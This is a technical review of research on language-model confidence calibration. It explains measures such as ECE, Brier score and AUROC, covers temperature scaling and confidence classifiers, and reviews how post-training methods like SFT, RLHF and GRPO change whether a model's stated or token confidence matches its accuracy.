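# Can a language model's expressed confidence be trained independently of its answers?

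## Answers, confidence and what independence could mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model can answer a question and, on request, add a statement of how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly confident". For a user who cannot check the answer, that statement may be the only sign of whether to rely on it. Software also uses it to decide whether to act on an answer, look something up or hand the case to a person.

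*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models usually state confidence between 80% and 100%. The three models tested, all from 2024, answered about a third of expert-level chemistry questions correctly, and their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of about 50 percentage points.

One remedy is to train the confidence itself. If training can change a model's confidence without changing its answers, a developer could fix an overconfident model without reducing its accuracy. But training could then also make a model sound more confident than before, and tests of its answers would not detect the change. Few developers publish any other kind of test. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including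 GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

### Three ways to get a confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier methods that need no extra training into three families, and most of the literature divides them the same way.

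Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in words or numbers. It takes a few extra tokens and can be read from the text alone, so it is the only measure of confidence most users see.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Let $q_k$ be the probability the model gave to the $k$-th token of the answer, in view of the question and the tokens already written. An answer of $n$ tokens then has the probability

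$$P = q_1 \cdot q_2 \cdots q_n.$$

Longer answers get lower probabilities because each token adds another factor to the product, so researchers often use the geometric mean, $P^{1/n}$. The result also depends on the text before the answer, an effect that Kim and Kang (2026) measured in detail in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

To measure sampling agreement, a researcher asks the model the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, groups the answers that mean the same, and takes the share of the largest group. If seven out of ten answers match, the agreement is 70%. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 9,500 tokens per mathematics question, compared with about 10 for a confidence that the model stated before it began to answer.

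Some methods fall between the families. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of "True". This is a token probability, but it measures the model's judgment of the answer and may be quite different from the probability of the answer's own tokens.

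The three kinds of confidence differ in how closely they depend on the answers. Token confidence and sampling agreement both come from the probability distribution that produces the answers, so for a fixed prompt, neither can change unless that distribution does. They can change while the answers stay the same only if "the same answers" means the same most likely answers. For example, training might raise the share of samples that give "Paris" from six in ten to nine in ten, leaving Paris the most common answer. Stated confidence is less constrained, because the model samples the tokens "80%" in a further draw, and the arithmetic doesn't require that draw to match the one that produced the answer. Whether confidence can be trained independently of answers is therefore mostly a question about stated confidence.

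In practice, these kinds of confidence can be only weakly correlated. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three signals in five small Qwen2.5 models: stated confidence, sampling agreement, and a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations). Raw stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other two.

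### What the stages of training do

Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text by raising the probability of each token that came next. Any later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token objective to chosen examples, typically questions with good replies. If those replies contain statements of confidence, the model learns to imitate them too.

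Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, which compares a final number with the known solution or runs a program against its tests. The checker gives a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

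The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question it samples a group of replies, scores each one, and computes how far each score $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two replies out of eight are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the replies with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, with a cap on the size of each step.

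An accuracy reward is the same for a right answer given at 55% confidence as for one given at 99%, so it does not directly favor either number. Plain GRPO also applies one advantage to the whole reply, so if the reply includes a statement of confidence, training raises or lowers the probability of that statement along with the answer's, even though the reward did not depend on it.

### Three models with the same hundred answers

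Suppose three models give the same answers to the same 100 questions, and 70 of those answers are right. Model A reports 95% confidence every time, and Model B reports 70%. Model C reports 90% on 60 of the questions, where it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, where it gets 16 right.

Calibration asks whether answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of answers $n_b$:

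$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

The value shifts somewhat with the choice of bins. The Brier score needs none. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one.

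Discrimination, a different property, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
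|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on all 100 answers | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| B | 70% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 60 answers, 40% on 40 answers | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

For a model that always reports the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an ECE of $|a-q|$ and a Brier score of $q^2 + a(1-2q)$. Model A's row follows from $q = 0.95$ and $a = 0.7$. For Model C's AUROC, pairing each of its 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones makes 2,100 pairs. In 1,296 of them the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 40%, in 708 the two tie, and in 96 the order is reversed. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

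No accuracy test could tell these models apart, since the answers are identical. The answers do not fix the confidence.

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence is nearly useless. A user with time to double-check 40 of the 100 answers would have to choose them at random and would catch 12 of the 30 errors on average. With Model C, the same user would check the 40 low-confidence answers and catch 24. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists constant reporters like Model B as a degenerate case of calibration and a way to cheat the measure.

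The Brier score equals $a(1-a)$, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term called resolution, which measures how well confidence sorts the answers into groups with different accuracy. The first term depends only on the answers, so it is 0.21 for all three models. Overconfidence adds about 0.06 to Model A's score, Model B has neither a penalty nor any resolution, and resolution lowers Model C's score by 0.06. A fixed correction is enough to get from A to B. The best-known kind is temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by one fitted number. Getting from B to C requires information about which answers are likely to be wrong, which a fixed correction cannot supply. A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones while being poorly calibrated. If Model C reported 99% and 95% instead of 90% and 40%, its AUROC would stay at 0.79, but its ECE would rise to 0.27.

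Real models come close to both A and B. When Ghosh and colleagues asked their five models for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, which is how Model A behaves. They also asked for verbal labels and turned these into calibrated probabilities. On 842 matched questions, these probabilities had a better ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, they never rose above 50%, on questions that the models got right 28% of the time, which is roughly how Model B behaves. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better, but a good ECE can hide poor resolution at any size.

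A second problem with before-and-after comparisons is that ECE can fall just because accuracy rose, so a fall is weak evidence that training changed the model's confidence. If Model A learned to get 85 answers right and still reported 95%, its ECE would fall from 0.25 to 0.10. Yang and colleagues found the same effect across real model pairs, where larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons). The effect also seems to appear in a training run by Li and colleagues, who rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for accuracy only. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 44% to 52% and its ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.46, which is consistent with a mean confidence in the high nineties both before and after training. AUROC barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.63.

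### Four claims that "independent" can express

Papers on this subject describe confidence and answers as independent, decoupled, detached or orthogonal. These words refer to at least four different claims, and readers often mistake evidence for one for evidence of another.

**Separability** is the claim that training can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Only an intervention can test it. The three models above show that the idea is coherent, but not that it holds for a network whose answers and confidence pass through the same weights. Results from prompting hint that it might. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or as a layman, the stated confidence changed and the accuracy stayed about the same. The usual evidence from training is similar. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo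 and colleagues (2026) improved the calibration of five reinforcement learning methods over 16 benchmarks with comparable accuracy. Comparable accuracy is a weaker finding than unchanged answers, since a model can lose ten right answers, gain ten others and keep the same score.

Separability implies very little about the other three claims. Training that turns Model B into Model C changes none of the answers but makes the model's confidence track correctness. That confidence may still depend heavily on the answer given. It may even come from the same internal signal as the answer, if training changes only the last step, which turns that signal into words.

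**Statistical unrelatedness** is the claim that a particular model's confidence, as the model stands, carries no information about whether its answers are right. Models A and B fit this claim, and so do some real models. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) measured AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52 for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two reasoning and knowledge tests, before any confidence training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. The claim does not hold for every model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), the much larger Gemma 3 27B reached an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia questions.

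A model's confidence can depend on its answer even when it doesn't indicate whether that answer is correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes internal components that respond to the answer a model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Uninformative confidence is not necessarily easy to retrain, because a model that always reports 95% might do so using weights that its answers also need. A single signal, such as how familiar a phrase is, could drive both the answer and the confidence, yet be unrelated to correctness on a set of trick questions.

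Seo and colleagues use the term **answer-independence** for the claim that a model's reported confidence doesn't depend on the answer it actually gave. To test this, they gave two of the models up to 30 different sampled answers to the same question and compared the resulting distributions over confidence levels. Most pairs of distributions were nearly the same, with a long tail of exceptions. Kim and Kang found a milder form of answer-independence. A correct reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, but an answer of the wrong type, borrowed from another question, received an average confidence of 0.18. So confidence in those models did depend on the answer, but too coarsely to separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The dependence is stronger still in Gemma 3 27B. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the internal signals of the answer tokens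 with averages, the model's confidence in answers it had rated highly dropped to the lowest class. How far answer-independence holds seems to vary with the model and the test.

Confidence can be informative even when it doesn't depend on the answer. The clearest case is a model that states its confidence before answering. Li and colleagues trained one this way and got AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74 across mathematics, code and factual questions, compared with 0.69 to 0.80 for sampling agreement. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly, with good results on familiar kinds of question and poorer calibration on new ones. Some questions are harder than others, so an estimate of difficulty can rank answers quite well without using their content. Training the model to state a different confidence can still change its answer,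 because the stated number is part of the text from which it generates the answer. The confidence report and the later answer may also draw on the same internal signal.

**Separate representation** is the claim that a model encodes its answer and its confidence in different places. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that the direction in a model's activations that predicts its accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction that predicts its stated confidence. This doesn't show that the stated confidence is empty or that training could adjust it freely. Kumaran and colleagues borrow a distinction from neuroscience between first-order accounts, in which confidence is a direct readout of the signal that produced the decision, and second-order accounts, in which a partly separate computation evaluates the decision afterwards. Second-order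 confidence can catch errors that first-order confidence cannot, so separation may be what makes a report informative. Second-order confidence also still depends on the answer, because the evaluation takes the answer as its input.

Even when two signals have separate directions, changing one may affect the other, because later layers may use both and a training update changes weights that many signals share. Miao and Ungar pushed activations along the confidence direction while the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The harder they pushed, the more accuracy fell. The two directions had been at right angles under an earlier prompt but pointed against each other in this setting, so the geometry did not carry over between prompts.

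### Why the answers still set the target

A calibrated report still depends on the answers, because it has to match the rate at which they are right. Suppose Model C learns some of the material behind its 40 hard questions from further training, so that it now gets 28 of them right instead of 16. If it still reports 40% confidence on them, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.12. To stay calibrated, even Model B, whose confidence doesn't vary with the question, has to change the confidence it reports when its overall accuracy changes.

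Confidence can therefore change without the answers changing, but if the answers become more or less reliable, the old confidence is wrong. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing successive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) on questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not. A confidence report based only on a question's difficulty would be the same for both checkpoints, so it must be wrong for one of them. On a set of quiz questions, sampling agreement in an 8-billion-parameter model almost matched an estimator trained on the tested checkpoints, with AUROCs of 0.886 and 0.890. On the questions where the checkpoints differed, the AUROCs were 0.760 for sampling agreement and 0.825 for the estimator. Estimators trained on earlier checkpoints also did worse on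 those questions than the one trained on the tested checkpoints.

Their explanation is that many confidence functions fit any one checkpoint well, but only some of them rely on features that track what the model has learned. Models B and C are a small example, since their confidence reports are quite different but both have zero ECE on the same answers. Training confidence against a fixed set of answers can therefore succeed completely on those answers and still produce reports that are outdated after the model's next update.

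## Adjusting confidence while the answer model stays frozen

The simplest way to keep a model's answers fixed is to leave its weights unchanged and adjust only the confidence reported with each answer. A developer can rescale the model's existing confidence with a fixed formula, or train a second system to judge the answers.

### Temperature scaling

Before a model picks a token or an option, it gives each candidate $i$ a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number $T$ first:

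$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=1$, and 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 at $T=2.5$. The top option stays the same because dividing the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. To choose $T$, a developer finds the value that makes the probabilities best fit the results on questions with known answers.

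Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most likely next token, the model therefore writes the same text at every temperature. Under sampling, however, the software draws the top option 67% of the time at $T=1$ but only 47% at $T=2.5$, so if that option is correct, accuracy falls by 20 points. A developer can avoid this by generating the answers at one temperature and using the other only to compute confidence afterwards. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) did this for yes/no questions about whether one thing causes another. It rescaled the saved scores without rerunning the models, so every answer stayed the same. Higher temperatures improved the calibration of Gemma-31B, while Qwen2.5-72B, which was better calibrated to begin with, changed less.

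The same method works on stated confidence if the software first converts a report $c$ into log-odds:

$$c_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell/T}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Model A from the previous section reports 95% on every answer and is right 70% of the time. A temperature of about 3.5 lowers its reports to 70%, which makes it Model B. If Model A had been right only 40% of the time, no temperature could have calibrated it, because a report above 50% stays above 50% however large $T$ becomes. The fitted temperature then grows without limit. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applied the method to confidence estimates for software agents, capped $T$ at 15 for fits with no finite best value.

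### Why a temperature rarely repairs the ranking

A fixed, strictly increasing rescaling of confidence doesn't change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. For example, if a model reports 90% on a wrong answer and 80% on a right one, the wrong answer keeps the higher confidence at every temperature. Temperature scaling preserves order in this way for stated confidence, which is a single number per answer, and for token confidence on yes/no questions, where the probability of the chosen option depends only on the gap between the two options' scores.

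With three or more options the rule can fail, because the top probability depends on all the scores. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes, where one image has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 and another has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The first image has the higher confidence at $T=1$, but at $T=0.3$ the second does, with 0.77 against 0.59. Lowering the temperature raises the top probability more when the runner-up is far behind, and the first image has a close runner-up.

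So temperature can change AUROC on four-option questions, although Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) assume in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that it doesn't. Their assumption is probably close enough in practice. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking, and that improving the ranking required methods that used more information about each input.

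### From a 2022 chatbot to reasoning models

The best-known result for language models comes from a quick side experiment in 2022, in which Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with RLHF. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on the replies that earn the most reward, and the model's token confidence was badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three different tests. Because the same temperature worked for all three, RLHF had apparently distorted the scale of this model's confidence much more than the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo.

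Temperature scaling still works on some later chat models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues fitted a temperature of 4.1 to GPT-4o on four-option factual questions, which gave an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. But the right temperature varies with the task as well as the model. *BALAR* (2026) fitted temperatures to the answer probabilities of a system that gathers information through dialogue. On a medical task, every fitted temperature was above 1, and scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 1.4 to 6.0. On another task, the fitted temperatures were below 1, so a temperature fitted on the medical task would have worsened calibration there.

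The 2022 warning looks justified for the stated confidence of models trained with RLVR. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, fitted a temperature to such a model's reports on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and got about 47.9. At that temperature a stated 95% becomes 51.5%, and a stated 80% becomes 50.7%. Reports that had ranged from 50% to 100% all ended up between 50% and 62%. This removes most of the overconfidence but leaves the scores almost constant. Their ranking is also unchanged, so a clinic using them to choose which answers a doctor should check would choose the same ones as before.

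Token confidence may be a better candidate for temperature scaling. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer's tokens was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but it ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.72. They suggest that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes the answer. Temperature scaling can correct poor calibration when the ranking is good, although their main comparison does not include it.

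### Free-text answers

Free text adds a complication because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, 2026) fitted a single temperature to the token probabilities of chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled ten short answers per question at that temperature, grouped them by meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups.

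In one version of the test, they graded the greedy answer, which the temperature cannot change. For the Qwen model, the spread of the samples separated right from wrong greedy answers better at the fitted temperature than at $T=1$. AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.849 on TriviaQA and from 0.590 to 0.707 on SQuAD, a reading test. Temperature can improve the ranking because it acts on every token before sampling, so the new spread is not a fixed function of the old one. This is clear evidence that confidence can be adjusted separately from answers, but it covers only sampling agreement on short answers, not stated confidence or long reasoning.

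In the other version, the graded answer came from the group with the highest confidence. Changing the temperature changes the samples, which can change the answer even when the weights are frozen.

More flexible corrections did worse in most of these tests. One used a small added network to set a separate temperature for each token. Its AUROC on SQuAD was 0.575, below the unadjusted model's, and Lamb and colleagues think the network overfitted to filler words. *CHAIN* (2026) compared six standard corrections on yes/no forecasts, and temperature scaling again did best on average.

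### Classifiers and probes

A separate classifier can use information that the original confidence lacks. Researchers collect the frozen model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the mark. Two studies tried this on models trained with RLVR and got very different results.

Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter model to read each question and the first model's full solution, and output the probability that the answer was correct. They also trained a linear probe on the first model's final-layer activations, which takes far less computation than running two large models. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on statistics of the token probabilities from Qwen3-8B's solutions. Their tests included AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems.

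| Estimator | Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 7B model (Damani and colleagues) | HotpotQA | 0.37 (stated) | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Second 7B model | Six new tasks | 0.46 (stated) | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | HotpotQA | 0.37 (stated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | Six new tasks | 0.46 (stated) | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Small network (Ma and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 0.370 (token), 0.515 (stated) | 0.363 | 0.642 |

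The two studies' starting errors of 0.37 match only by coincidence, because Damani and colleagues started from stated confidence, while the other study's 0.370 is for token confidence. Compared with the same model's stated confidence, the small network cut ECE from 0.515 to 0.363, which is a real improvement but still a poor result.

The estimators also had very different inputs. A model that reads the whole solution can detect a wrong step or a fact that the source paragraphs don't support, unlike a network that receives only token statistics and has far less capacity. The tests differed too. Damani and colleagues had trained their classifier on HotpotQA, the task used to test it, while the AIME problems used to test the small network are probably harder than most of its training data.

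Ma and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations too much for later corrections to work. On AIME 2024, the raw token confidence had an AUROC of 0.736, and the network trained on token statistics lowered it to 0.642, so the network lost some of the useful information that was still there. Average AUROC across their five mathematics tests also fell, from 0.749 to 0.575, and ECE rose on all three of their coding tests. These results are evidence against one weak estimator, but they show little about what a stronger one could have found in the same model.

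The HotpotQA result is less impressive than the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.07 makes it look. The first model was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same values it would get by stating 100% every time. Replacing every report with 63% would bring ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.23, and the second model's Brier score of 0.22 is only slightly better. On the new tasks its Brier score was 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by reporting 50% on everything.

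The evidence for classifiers is stronger in mathematics. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment there, the first model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, while the second model, the classifier, reached 0.78. The classifier's Brier score was 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a constant confidence equal to the first model's accuracy. The solutions evidently contained a good deal of information about their correctness that the first model's stated confidence did not reflect. Outside mathematics, though, this classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.55.

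Other classifiers have had similar trouble with new tasks. *GrACE* (2025) tested Apricot, a separate confidence model, and found that its AUROC fell by 16% on average when the subject matter changed. The paper attributes the drop to Apricot's heavy reliance on the content of the question, a shortcut that predicts difficulty well only on familiar material.

A confidence predictor can still rank questions well on a new task even when its probabilities are poorly scaled. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of their question-only predictor, a fine-tuned copy of a 52-billion-parameter model, on trivia alone. On arithmetic it still had an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training that included arithmetic. A simple rescaling might have closed much of that gap. On a task that asks for the last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.61, which rescaling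 the predictor's scores could not have raised.

### The model's own report

These methods show that confidence can be trained independently of answers in the system as a whole. Adding the classifier to Damani and colleagues' first model gives the user a better confidence estimate and leaves the answers exactly the same. But the model itself has not changed. It still outputs 100% when asked how sure it is, and anyone who runs it without the classifier gets that figure.

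The attached number also doesn't affect the model's own decisions unless someone feeds it back in. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues let GPT-4o decline questions, it declined about half the time when its rescaled confidence was 77%. Using a different temperature for the rescaling would have changed that figure, but not which questions GPT-4o declined. A correction applied after an agent has finished therefore can't help it decide whether to look something up.

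A good classifier may not be measuring the uncertainty of the model it is attached to. It may have learned which questions are hard for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different pretraining data, and found that each predicted its own success only somewhat better than the other's. This hardly matters to a user who wants to know which answers to check, but it matters more to a developer who wants the model itself to report its uncertainty, because the training then has to change weights that also produce the answers.

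## Comparing models before and after post-training

Post-training changes the weights that produce both a model's answers and its confidence. Researchers have measured the same model at several stages of training to see how each changes. Many of these studies use token confidence, because a base model (a model straight after pretraining) often doesn't rate its own answer when asked.

### GPT-4 and the first replications

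OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the post-trained one on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, OpenAI took the probability the model gave to each of the options A, B, C and D, grouped options with similar probabilities, and plotted how often the options in each group were right. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.007, but the error rose to 0.074 after post-training. Accuracy hardly changed on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams, where OpenAI reports an average of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF.

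An ECE of 0.074 looks small partly because the plot pools all four options. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 97% and the other three 1% each, and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence in its choice is 27 percentage points too high, but its pooled ECE is only 0.135, because three quarters of the pooled probabilities are for rejected options, and those are too low by only 9 percentage points on average.

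None of the newer model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed repeats OpenAI's test, so most of the later evidence comes from outside researchers working with smaller, open models. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues made the same comparison between the public base version of Llama-2-70B and its chat version, which was trained with RLHF. RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the model's token confidence. When confidence was measured by agreement among the chat model's sampled answers, its ECE was 0.151 on TriviaQA, 0.266 on science exam questions, and 0.405 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

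Both comparisons leave out the steps between the base model and the finished one. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after each step. The first step was instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions paired with good replies, and the second was RLHF with its usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Instruction tuning worsened calibration while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Three epochs (passes through the data) of RLHF then added no significant calibration error. Instruction tuning on replies generated by an OpenAI model worsened calibration more than tuning on an equal number of replies written by volunteers, which were more varied.

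These findings are compatible. OpenAI's comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so the loss of calibration could have come from instruction tuning, RLHF or both. But the LLaMA result doesn't show that RLHF preserves calibration in general. The RLHF run was small and used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA had already limited the loss of calibration in the instruction-tuning experiments, so it may have done the same for RLHF. RLHF may also do less further harm to calibration when a model is already miscalibrated.

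Zhu and colleagues also tracked calibration during pretraining, using public checkpoints of the Pythia models. On MMLU these models barely beat random guessing at any size, but the larger ones had steadily lower ECE because they were less confident in the options they chose. Calibration can evidently improve a great deal with almost no change in accuracy.

### Rising confidence during GRPO

RLVR is newer than these studies and usually involves much more training than the LLaMA run. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024 during training. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers.

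ECE can fall just because accuracy improves, so the paper also measures overconfidence alone, by counting only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though the model was getting more answers right, so confidence grew faster than accuracy.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares public reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.156, which was 0.042 higher than its counterpart's. Two models trained by SFT alone also had higher ECEs than their counterparts, by 0.073 and 0.015, while calibration was better after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it is evidence against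 a simple rule that SFT helps calibration and reinforcement learning harms it.

### One model, the same data, different training

Two studies from 2026 come closer to a controlled experiment. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data, one with SFT, one with GRPO, and one with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. On four multiple-choice or classification tests, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. On the other three tests, they used the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

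*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) compared SFT with GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes, with 500 training examples per task. It measured the token confidence of the final choice.

| Model and test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tests (Xie and colleagues) | None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
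| | SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| | GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| | DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA (Yaldiz and colleagues) | None added | 80.5% | 0.168 | – |
| | SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 | – |
| | GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | – |

SFT gave the best calibration in both studies. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but in their results both methods lowered ECE relative to the starting model. GRPO barely changed AUROC, and DPO lowered it. The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so these runs show the effect of further reinforcement learning.

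The falls in ECE under GRPO probably came from gains in accuracy rather than lower confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives the mean confidence. For Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, that sum is about 97% before training, 99% after GRPO and 87% after SFT.

On TriviaQA, SFT lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 54.2% to 52.5%, but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain these improvements. However, the training data included self-evaluation questions, so this SFT run trained the model's confidence directly as well as its answers.

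The comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues is complicated by a different factor, because their GRPO models reason before choosing an answer and their SFT models choose immediately. To test the effect of this reasoning, they took questions that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The models switched to the new choice in 92% to 100% of cases and were again almost certain. The probability of the final token apparently reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a choice, and is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is sound. Some of the gap between SFT and GRPO may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training algorithm.

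### Why cross-entropy favors calibration

Pretraining and SFT both minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is a proper scoring rule. Take a group of yes/no questions that a model can't tell apart, where "yes" is right 70% of the time, and let $q$ be the probability the model gives to "yes". The expected loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

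which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A model that gives "yes" 95% pays heavily for the 30% of cases where it is wrong.

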